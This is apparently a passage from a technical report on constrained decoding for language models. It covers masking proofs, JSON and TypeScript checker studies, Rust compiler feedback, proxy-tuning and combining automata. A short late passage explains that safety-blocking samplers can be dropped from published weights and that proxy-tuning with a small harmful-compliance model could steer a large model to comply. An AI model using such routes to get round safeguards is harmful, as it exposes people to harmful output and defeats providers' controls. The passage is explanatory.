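Fix the prompt x and the reasoning R that the model has already written, and let Y\* be the correct answer, written as T tokens. At each step t, masking divides the probability of the next token by the allowed mass, Z_t. If the mask allows every token of Y\*, then

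P_C(Y\* | x, R) = P(Y\* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y\* | x, R),

where P_C is the probability under the mask. The inequality holds because no Z_t is greater than 1. If the mask removes any probability along the way, the correct answer becomes strictly more likely.

Suppose the correct answer is 18 and the software expects a bare number. After its reasoning, a model writes "18" with probability 0.6, "$18" with 0.3 and "16" with 0.1. A mask that allows only digits removes "$18" and raises the probability of "18" to 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86.

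This is compatible with the distortion that masking causes. Masking gives some valid outputs, such as 00000 in the five-bit example, far more than their share of probability, but it doesn't make any valid output less likely.

The proof doesn't need the reasoning to be fixed. If the mask covers the whole reply, including a reasoning field, each complete reply it allows is still at least as likely as it was without the mask. Accuracy is the total probability of the correct replies, so a mask can lower a model's expected accuracy only by removing replies that the grader would have accepted.

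### When the conditions fail

Whether a mask helps or harms accuracy can depend on how strictly the grader treats format. In the example above, a person would accept "$18" as correct. By that standard, accuracy is 0.9 without the mask and 0.86 with it, so the same mask now does harm. Nguyen and colleagues count a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. They reject even valid JSON inside a Markdown code fence (the marks that set off a block of code), although many programs strip these marks automatically. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% without a mask and 86.7% with one, because only 0.2% of its unmasked replies met the format requirement. In defence of this standard, they argue that a developer who accepts code fences should write a mask that allows them.

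The mask must also allow the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues call this condition "soundness", but in this report's terms it is a form of completeness, because a sound checker accepts only valid outputs. A mask that fixes the format and leaves the answer field open usually meets the condition. Stricter masks may not. For example, a checker for program code can reject correct programs.

In one of their own experiments, accuracy fell when the mask conflicted with the prompt. Qwen3.5-4B was right 94.6% of the time when asked to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". When a mask banned these two words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad", it was right 85.8% of the time, even though the substitutes counted as correct.

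A similar mismatch may explain a result that seems to contradict the proof. Reddy and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's masked accuracy on GSM8K fell from 49.4% to 45.9% when the answer field had to hold an integer instead of text. But the prompt they print describes the field as text, so the stricter mask would have blocked the quotation marks the prompt called for.

Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 91.1% on GSM8K with a JSON prompt alone and 86.4% with the mask, even though both scores require valid JSON. The other five models all scored higher with the mask. If the prompts were the same, the most likely cause is that the mask excluded some valid replies, for example by allowing fewer spaces and line breaks than JSON does.

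### Separating the mask from the format

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, and used a separate 32-billion-parameter model to extract answers. They compared replies generated with and without masking from the same prompt, and distinguished three kinds of constraint. A format constraint enforces only the JSON format. A validity constraint also uses what can be known about the answer from the question, such as that it must have exactly four letters. A reasoning constraint controls how the model reasons.

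They also compared two ways of arranging the reply. In one, the model reasons inside a JSON field, so the mask applies from the first token. In the other, called InWriting, it reasons in free text and then gives the answer in JSON, and the mask applies only to that last part. These are some of the accuracies on Last Letter, in percent:

| Model | All JSON, no mask | All JSON, format and validity | InWriting, no mask | InWriting, format | InWriting, format and validity |
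|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 60.9 | 69.1 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

Comparing results across a row within one arrangement shows the effect of the mask, which is never negative. With InWriting, the format constraint alone changed little, except in Qwen3.5-2B, which often failed to produce the JSON without it. The validity constraint helped much more. Llama's gain of 17.4 points, the largest that Nguyen and colleagues report for this constraint, came entirely from the four-letter rule.

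Some of that gain comes from formatting fixes that a few lines of code could make, such as turning "H E N E" into "HENE". Some comes from correcting real mistakes. In one reply the model listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". When exactly four letters were required, it wrote "oyaa". But for most tasks, much less is known about the answer in advance. On GSM8K, where the answer only had to be a non-negative whole number, format and validity constraints together raised InWriting accuracy by 2 to 4 points in most models.

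Comparing the two arrangements with the mask on in both shows the effect of the format. Llama scored 2.0% when it had to reason inside JSON and 71.0% when it could reason in free text first. The largest model lost only 2.4 points when reasoning inside JSON, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better with everything in JSON.

One reason output constraints can lower accuracy is that some models reason less inside JSON. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 73 tokens and 9.8% accuracy in masked JSON, compared with 157 tokens and 65.2% accuracy with InWriting. The prompt matters at least as much. On the same task, Kurt showed Llama 3 8B one worked example and got 77%, with all the reasoning inside masked JSON. Nguyen and colleagues gave no example and got 2.0%. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, but an inability to reason in JSON can't explain a gap that large.

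Constraining the reasoning itself had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues forced each model to begin with "Let's think step by step", a phrase known to improve some models' answers. On GSM8K, this changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +2.5 points. On problems from AIME 2026, a difficult mathematics competition, three models improved by about 1 to 2 points, but Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. AIME scores varied by several points from run to run, so even that drop may be partly due to chance. The proof does not rule out a loss of accuracy here, because a forced opening removes replies that would have begun differently and reached the right answer.

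The mask itself rarely lowers accuracy when the software needs a strict format anyway and the checker allows every acceptable answer. The large losses come mostly from prompts that don't explain the format and from formats that leave too little room for reasoning. A developer can avoid both by letting the model reason in free text and masking only the answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens per reply in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Their schemas had at most two fields, though, so the tests don't show what happens when a hard problem also needs a complicated output format.

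## When the checker rejects correct answers: the case of typed code

The proof that a mask cannot lower accuracy assumes that the checker allows every correct answer. A JSON checker can come close to this, but a checker for a programming language has to apply much more complicated rules to unfinished programs. Its developers often leave out the parts of the language they can't handle, so it also blocks correct programs that use those parts.

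Researchers have studied this most closely in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. A type is the kind of value an expression has, such as a number or a piece of text. The TypeScript compiler checks a program before it runs and rejects code that uses a value of the wrong type.

### Checking types while the model writes

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which only 6% of the compilation errors in model-written TypeScript were syntax errors. The other 94% were type errors, which a grammar can't catch. The paper's method, type-constrained decoding, therefore also checks types. It keeps a list of the variables and functions declared so far, with their types, and accepts a token only if the text can still become a well-typed program.

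In one of their examples, `num` holds a number and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects text.

| Possible continuation | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | reject | the bracket is still open |
| `ber` | reject | the program has no variable called `number` |
| `()` | reject | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | reject | `parseInt` would receive a number |
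| `.toString()` | accept | this turns the number into text |

Without the checker, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)` and the program didn't compile. With it, the model chose `.toString()`.

The checker can't reject `num` merely because it has the wrong type, since a later operation may convert it. It therefore searches for a chain of operations from the current type to the required one. These chains can grow without limit, so the search skips very complicated types. This makes the checker incomplete, meaning that it may reject a valid program. Mündler and colleagues prove for a simplified language that the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a text with no well-typed completion. Their TypeScript version also leaves out user-defined classes, most imports, and calls to functions defined later in the program.

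The decoder draws a token, checks it, and draws again from the remaining tokens if the check fails. This gives the same probabilities as masking without computing a full mask. With the smallest model, the first token drawn passed the check 99.4% of the time. Type checking still raised the median time per program by 39% on one benchmark and 52% on the other.

Those benchmarks were HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with tests for each answer. Mündler and colleagues used six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. When the models wrote programs from a description, compilation errors fell by an average of 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by a relative 3.5% on average, much less than the fall in errors, because most of the faulty programs compiled but did the wrong thing. The relative gain was 37% when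 the models had to repair a program that had failed to compile.

### The same checker with the opposite result

In June 2026, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, reported a rerun with the same checker and the same six models. They used three temperatures and ran each setting ten times, with only the smallest model and the best one on MBPP. Unconstrained decoding produced more working programs in all 24 settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 22 of them. These are the HumanEval percentages at temperature 0.1:

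| Model | Working, no checker | Working, with checker | Compiled, no checker | Compiled, with checker | Ran out of tokens or time, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7 | 32.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4 | 67.6 | 98.3 | 94.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3 | 72.3 | 98.1 | 90.9 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 | 68.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 | 6.0 |
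| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3 | 46.5 | 92.6 | 94.9 | 4.4 |

For four of the six models, the checker even lowered the share of programs that compiled, mainly because a program cut off at the limit is usually incomplete.

### Why the two studies disagree

The main reason is how Mündler and colleagues counted. Because their checker doesn't support all of TypeScript, they tried to estimate what a full one would achieve. They kept every program that compiled when the model wrote it without the checker, and had the model write the others again with the checker on. A program that doesn't compile can't pass any test, so this procedure can never reduce the number of working programs.

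Biagiola and colleagues left the checker on for every program. The effect is clearest at temperature 1, the only setting that both studies used. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B on HumanEval:

| Study | Failed to compile, no checker | Failed to compile, with checker | Working, no checker | Working, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mündler and colleagues (checker only after a failure) | 2.7% | 0.3% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
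| Biagiola and colleagues (checker always on) | 2.8% | 5.8% | 81.5% | 74.7% |

The two studies report nearly the same performance for the model without the checker. Their results differ only when the checker also constrains programs that would have compiled without it.

The earlier study also gave the constrained model a second attempt at each failed program, while the unconstrained model had only one attempt. Qwen's gain of 2.2 points amounts to about 14 of 636 programs, and a second unconstrained attempt might have fixed some of them too. Still, the procedure is sensible for developers because it keeps every program that already works and needs a second attempt only when the first fails to compile.

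Biagiola and colleagues attribute the loss of working programs to the budget of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens, which constrained runs often exhausted. That can't fully explain Qwen's 10-point loss at temperature 0.1, because only 3.5% of its programs hit a limit. The checking software also crashed on some of Qwen's programs, and avoiding those crashes later recovered about 3 points. A better implementation might not crash, so the 10 points probably overstate the unavoidable harm from an incomplete checker. But among the programs that compiled, about 80% worked with the checker and 84% without it.

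### What the model writes, the task accepts and the checker accepts

To explain the losses, Biagiola and colleagues compare three sets of programs, which they call languages. The model language contains the programs the model is reasonably likely to write. The target language contains the programs the task accepts, here all valid TypeScript. The constrained language contains the programs the checker accepts.

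An incomplete checker does harm only when it rejects valid programs that the model would otherwise write. For example, a checker that supports only Java 8 wouldn't hinder a model trained only on Java 8, even if the task also accepted the newer features of Java 25.

Biagiola and colleagues define alignment as the size of the overlap of all three sets divided by the size of their union. Because there are infinitely many valid programs, this ratio mainly illustrates the idea. In practice, they count how many of the model's own programs pass the checker. The checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without constraints.

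One rejected program counted the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Its main function called a helper, `isPalindrome`, which the model defined further down. TypeScript allows such forward references, and programmers use them often, but the checker accepts only names that are already declared.

When the model tries to continue `if (is` with `Palindrome`, the checker blocks it. The model instead writes `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number, even if that name had a very low probability before rescaling. The loop counter is always a number, so if the rest of the loop stays the same, the test is always false and both counts stay at zero. The model then tries to write the missing logic in a helper called `isN`, which the program never calls. The program compiles but gives the wrong answer. In other cases, the forced `isNaN` causes the model to repeat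 the same text until the budget runs out.

Biagiola and colleagues tested this explanation by computing how probable the finished programs were under the base model. At temperature 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less probable on 22% of the tasks, averaged over models and benchmarks, and more probable on only 2%. For Gemma-2-2B, the programs that ran out of budget were the least probable. On tasks where both methods produced a working program, the probabilities were almost the same.

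Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *ChopChop* with a grammar they wrote for a small part of TypeScript and tested on 72 tasks at five temperatures. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 214 of 360 programs compiled without the grammar and only 126 with it. When the grammar blocked `new Array`, for example, the model wrote `newArray`, a function that doesn't exist. Adding type checks raised the total to 274, and Mündler and colleagues' checker, which covers more of the language, reached 337. But Nagy and colleagues had chosen tasks that could be solved in that part of TypeScript, and they checked only whether programs compiled.

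They had also told the models in the prompt to avoid the unsupported features. This is the easiest way to bring a model's output closer to what its checker supports, and it doesn't change the weights. But the models tended to follow the instruction less as the temperature rose.

### Training the model to suit the checker

Biagiola and colleagues instead fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-32B to write programs that the checker accepts. They used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if a program passed and 0 if it didn't. They trained on tasks where fewer than 10% of the model's programs had passed.

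In Gemma-2-2B, this cut the number of programs that ran out of time by 53% to 73%, and the number that ran out of tokens by 74% to 94%. The share of working programs changed as follows:

| Model and benchmark | With checker, before | With checker, after | No checker, before | No checker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, HumanEval | 32.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 32.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 44.9% | 46.6% | 50.4% | 48.5% |
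| Qwen-2.5-32B, HumanEval | 72.3% | 77.6% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, MBPP | 70.1% | 76.3% | 79.5% | 80.1% |

Qwen improved considerably with the checker on, though it still did better without it. Gemma's gap on HumanEval closed only because the model became worse without the checker. Biagiola and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favours programs that pass the type check even if they do the wrong thing. The training tasks were also part of the final test benchmarks, so the improvement on new tasks may be smaller.

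Developers have to retrain the model to make the rule workable, but premise 3 depends on the weights staying fixed. The retraining also reduces the smaller model's programming ability, and nobody measured its effect on other abilities. A checker with different gaps would probably need its own round of training.

### How much a complete checker helps

The other repair is to make the checker accept more correct code. This takes work for forward references, where code uses a name before defining it. Biagiola and colleagues argue that a checker can't handle them token by token without sometimes going back to revise earlier text. A checker could instead accept the unknown name and prevent the program from ending until the model had defined it, much as a translation can add a required word later. It would then have to make sure that at least one possible definition still fit every call.

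To see what completeness is worth, Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple format for configuration files whose grammar they could cover in full. They then removed one feature at a time from the grammar. Every document can still be written without these features, so the restrictions take away only ways of writing it. These are the percentages of outputs that exactly matched the reference answer on 100 tasks:

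| Grammar | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before "=" | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar raised the small model's score by 54% of its original value and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 2.5%. It made no difference to the largest model, which almost never made a syntax error. Banning the space before the equals sign cut the largest model's score by 97%, and nearly all of its runs ended at the limit of 60 seconds or 512 tokens. Banning every optional space, a stricter rule, did less harm. The damage therefore depends more on whether a rule forbids something the model habitually writes than on how much the rule forbids.

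This experiment tested only syntax, so it doesn't show that a complete type checker would help as much. The TOML grammar also wasn't fully sound because it allowed duplicate keys, which caused 66 of the 102 invalid outputs from Qwen-2.5-32B.

### Using the compiler's errors as feedback

A checker cannot be both sound and complete for most full programming languages, so developers usually have to choose between them. Biagiola and colleagues favour soundness because the guarantee depends on it. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the TypeScript method, chose completeness for Rust, a language with especially strict rules about memory.

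Their program completes an unfinished Rust file by closing brackets and filling gaps with placeholders that fit any type, then runs the ordinary compiler on the result. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the error message and starts again. Unlike a mask, this lets the model correct the earlier line that caused the problem. It also works with closed models because it doesn't need token probabilities.

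Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex, on Rust tasks chosen to produce many compilation errors. Without feedback, an average of 65.9% of outputs failed to compile. This fell to 20.7% with feedback after each complete attempt, and to 13.1% when the models also received feedback during writing. Feedback during writing also gave the highest share of working programs in 11 of 14 comparisons. The method leaves the models' weights unchanged and is designed never to reject a program that could still be completed, but it does not guarantee code that compiles, since some outputs still failed.

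## What modularity means: reusing, combining and removing constraints

A "modular" constraint may be one that works with other models, one that works together with other constraints, or one that a developer can remove without lasting effects. A method can have one of these properties without the others. Biagiola and colleagues retrained their models to suit one checker, whereas premise 4 is that the check is separate from the model.

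### Moving a constraint to another model

A grammar is the easiest constraint to reuse with a new model. In *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, Koo, Liu and He (2024) split the checker into two parts. One is an automaton that describes the rule in characters, independent of any model's vocabulary. The other turns a particular model's tokens back into characters. A program joins the two to make a checker for that model. For a new model, the developer keeps the rule and replaces only the vocabulary part. If the old model had a token for "true" and the new one has only "tr" and "ue", the new checker allows "tr" first and then "ue".

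The new checker is still sound, but it may lose valid outputs that can't be written in the new vocabulary. Koo and colleagues give the example of a rule for hexadecimal numbers, which use the letters A to F, and a vocabulary that covers only the digits 0 to 9. A new tokeniser can also make forced text harder for the model to continue. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* that after "Hello wor" the small model OLMo 2 1B gives "ld" a probability of only 0.0005, because its tokeniser always treats " world" as a single token.

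A constraint's effect on quality can also differ from one model to another. In Biagiola and colleagues' TOML tests, banning the space before "=" sharply lowered one Qwen model's score but barely changed another's.

Ctrl-G's surrogate approximates one base model, so a new base model needs a new surrogate. If the old and new base models shared a vocabulary, the old surrogate would still keep out invalid text, but its estimates of h would be for the old base model.

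A learned scorer can depend on the base model too. Controlled Decoding's scorer, for example, predicts the reward a reply will earn if the base model finishes it. Suppose a harmless reply earns 1 and a harmful one 0, and a reply begins "To get into a locked car, first". If one model goes on to recommend a locksmith 95% of the time and another 50% of the time, the correct values are 0.95 and 0.5. A scorer trained on the first model would score this opening far too high for the second.

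Mudgal and colleagues tested this by moving scorers from the PaLM 2 model they were trained for to two larger PaLM 2 models. One scorer rewarded long replies and the other helpful and harmless ones. Both did about as well as best-of-K, the strongest alternative method. But models from one family may complete replies in similar ways, so this is weak evidence that scorers transfer between unrelated models.

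### Proxy-tuning

Proxy-tuning transfers the effect of training from a small model to a large one. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, took a small model before and after fine-tuning and added the difference between its logits, s, to those of a large untuned model:

s = s(large) + s(small, tuned) − s(small, untuned)

After softmax, this multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities. It is the DExperts formula with α = 1.

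Suppose a text begins "If you swallow chewing gum, it", and the next word is either "stays" (in your stomach for years) or "passes" (through you). The large model gives each word a probability of 0.5. Fine-tuning has moved the small model's probabilities from 0.75 for "stays" and 0.25 for "passes" to 0.5 for each. Dividing the small model's new probabilities by its old ones gives ratios of 2/3 and 2. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.33 and 1, which rescale to 0.25 and 0.75. In this example, the combination is right more often than either the large model or the tuned small one, since both give "passes" a probability of only 0.5.

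The experiments used Llama 2, now several generations old. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model, in percent. The small models had 7 billion parameters, and for the last two rows they were specialists in trivia questions and Python:

| Test | Small, tuned | Large, untuned | Large, proxy-tuned | Large, directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
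| GSM8K mathematics | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Python, best of ten attempts | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |

Proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned versions of the larger model across five general tests, and 91% for the 13-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, it closed only 53% of the gap for the larger model.

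Proxy-tuning beat direct tuning on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the model's weights unchanged may preserve more knowledge. Results on TriviaQA, a more direct test of stored facts, give this idea less support. Direct tuning scored slightly higher there at 70 billion parameters, and its lead was larger at 13 billion, where it scored 59.5% against 55.9% for proxy-tuning.

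The formula requires all the models to share a vocabulary. Hayase and colleagues removed this requirement by converting each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. They steered an untuned Llama 3.1 8B with a tuned and an untuned OLMo 2 1B. Llama's score rose from 55.3% to 76.6% on GSM8K and from 27.8% to 59.5% on MMLU. The tuned OLMo model alone scored 51.9% and 35.2%. Llama's original MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it was probably failing to answer in the required way, and much of the gain may have come from fixing that. Writing one byte at a time is also slower.

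More recent work uses the same arithmetic to change how long a model reasons. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to make a 32-billion-parameter model reason at length. *DoubtLess* (2026) used a 0.6-billion-parameter model to shorten a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning. It cut the length by 31% and added about 4% more computation per token. Applying the same adjustments to randomly chosen tokens changed the length by only 1%, so most of the reduction came from the small model's guidance.

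*CoSteer* (2026) personalises replies without training. A small model on the user's device predicts each token twice, once with the user's private notes in its context and once without. The device uses the difference to adjust the predictions of a large model in the cloud. The cloud model never receives the notes, but it does receive every chosen token, including any private details in the reply.

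CoSteer beat proxy-tuning on eight of nine measures of overlap with reference texts in a personalised writing comparison, where a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model steered a 7-billion-parameter one. But for abstracts, the small model did better on two of the three measures by steering itself, without the large model. In another writing test, with a pair of Llama models, GPT-4o gave CoSteer's replies an overall rating of 7.29, compared with 7.69 for the large model alone without notes.

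### Combining hard constraints

Finite automata can be combined without weakening their guarantees. Suppose a notice may contain at most eight spaces, which limits it to nine words, and must include the phrase "subject to contract". The automaton for the length limit needs 10 states, one for each count from zero to eight spaces and one for more than eight. The automaton for the phrase needs 20, one for each number of characters matched so far, from zero to 19. A program enforces both rules with a product automaton, whose states are pairs such as "3 spaces, 8 characters matched". Each new character updates both halves of the pair, and a text is valid only if both halves accept it. There are 10 × 20 = 200 pairs, though some can never occur.

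Running the two checkers side by side and allowing whatever both allow can lead to a dead end. Suppose the notice has seven spaces so far and the phrase hasn't started. The length checker allows one more space, and the phrase checker allows the phrase to come later. But the phrase itself contains two spaces, so no valid ending is left. In the product automaton, no path leads from this pair of states to an accepting state, so a program can find the dead end in advance.

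The number of states can grow quickly. A third automaton with 30 states would raise the maximum to 6,000. Requiring ten keywords in any order takes at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, because the automaton has to record which ones have appeared. Zhang and colleagues combine keyword rules in this way in Ctrl-G, which slows down as the automaton grows. When Ctrl-G filled a gap in a story, adding required phrases and a length limit lowered its average quality rating only slightly, from 3.77 to 3.59, while GPT-4's rating fell from 3.79 to 3.10.

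If two rules contradict each other, the product automaton has no path to an accepting state, and the program can report the conflict before generating anything. Context-free grammars are harder to combine. One grammar can require equally many a's and b's, and another equally many b's and c's, but no context-free grammar can require both. No program can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they share any output. A context-free grammar and a finite automaton do combine into a new context-free grammar, though, so a developer can add a length limit or a word ban to a JSON grammar.

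### Combining learned scorers

Developers usually combine learned scorers by taking a weighted sum of their scores, and they can change the weights at any time without retraining. When Mudgal and colleagues selected replies for helpfulness and harmlessness alone, the replies also became longer. Adding a length penalty kept them at their original length, but the judging model then preferred them to the base model's replies less often.

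A weighted sum also lets a high score on one requirement make up for a low score on another. Suppose a developer uses one scorer for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, gives each a weight of 1, and wants every reply to score at least 0.5 for harmlessness. A reply with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness has a total of 1.1, so it beats a reply with 0.5 for each. A separate cut-off for each scorer would prevent this, but sometimes no candidate would pass them all.

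MuCoCO, which Kumar and colleagues describe in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021), looks for a sentence that does well on a main objective while meeting up to six constraints, such as formality and similarity in meaning to the original. It tries several sentence lengths, and if no candidate meets every constraint, it returns the one that does best on the main objective. To keep a guarantee, a program would have to return an error or a fixed reply instead, or the developer would have to decide in advance which constraint to drop and promise only the others.

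### Constraints inside constraints

Many requirements apply to only part of a reply. Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, examined 606 prompts from real applications that specified a format, and found that 68% had format requirements nested inside others. They built a benchmark of 600 prompts with up to three levels of nesting. One prompt requires a JSON object with a headline and a list of three items. The headline must include the words "report" and "policy" and be at most 60 characters long, and each item may have at most 15 words.

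GPT-5.5 met every requirement on 86.7% of the prompts without nesting, 49.3% of those with one level and 35.3% of those with three. Nesting may not explain the whole decline, since deeper prompts probably contain more requirements to break. GPT-5.5 met a larger share of individual requirements with three levels (66.9%) than with one (59.8%). Newer models may do better.

In the benchmark, models received the requirements as instructions. Mao and Chen say it is an open question whether decoding-time methods developed for flat constraints also work for nested ones. Grammars should suit nested format rules because they can attach each rule to the part of the output it governs. Rules for separate parts also apply one after another, so their sizes add instead of multiplying. A 10-state rule for the headline and a 20-state rule for the list would need about 30 states together. A limit on the whole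 reply, such as 100 words, would still multiply the number of states.

Contradictions are easy to create by accident. No headline of ten characters can include both "report" and "policy", although each rule can be met on its own. Mao and Chen avoided such cases by using a table of incompatible rules and calculating the shortest and longest possible text for each part. A service that lets users write their own rules would need a similar check.

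### Switching a constraint off

Turning off a mask or scorer, or setting λ to zero in Controlled Decoding, restores the base model exactly, so there is no need to run benchmarks to confirm that prompts run without the control are unaffected. This is the strongest sense in which decoding-time control preserves general abilities.

But whoever runs the sampler can switch the constraint off. If a company publishes a model's weights with a program that blocks harmful text, anyone can download the weights and leave out the program. The guarantee applies only to the deployed system, including its sampler, checker and settings. The effects of safety training are copied along with the weights, though later training can weaken them, as reasoning training did in s1.1-32B. A company that hosts the model itself can keep the constraint on for every customer.

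Proxy-tuning could also undermine safety. Someone could train a small model to comply with harmful requests, then use the resulting change in its predictions to make a large model more likely to comply. They would need the large model's token probabilities, so providers have a reason to withhold them.

### What hosted models allow

Proxy-tuning and CoSteer need the large model's probabilities at every step and a way to add the chosen token and continue. Hosted services often don't offer this. When Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and couldn't continue a partly written reply, so they could steer only single-token multiple-choice answers. Using a small model trained on news articles they had retrieved for the same questions, they raised accuracy on questions about recent events from 54.2% to 56.5%.

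Some newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, don't return token probabilities. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that several providers also reject an explicit temperature for reasoning models. Mao and Chen found this temperature restriction with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Customers of these services can still use the provider's schema feature, or methods that need only finished text, such as best-of-n and retrying until a reply passes a check.
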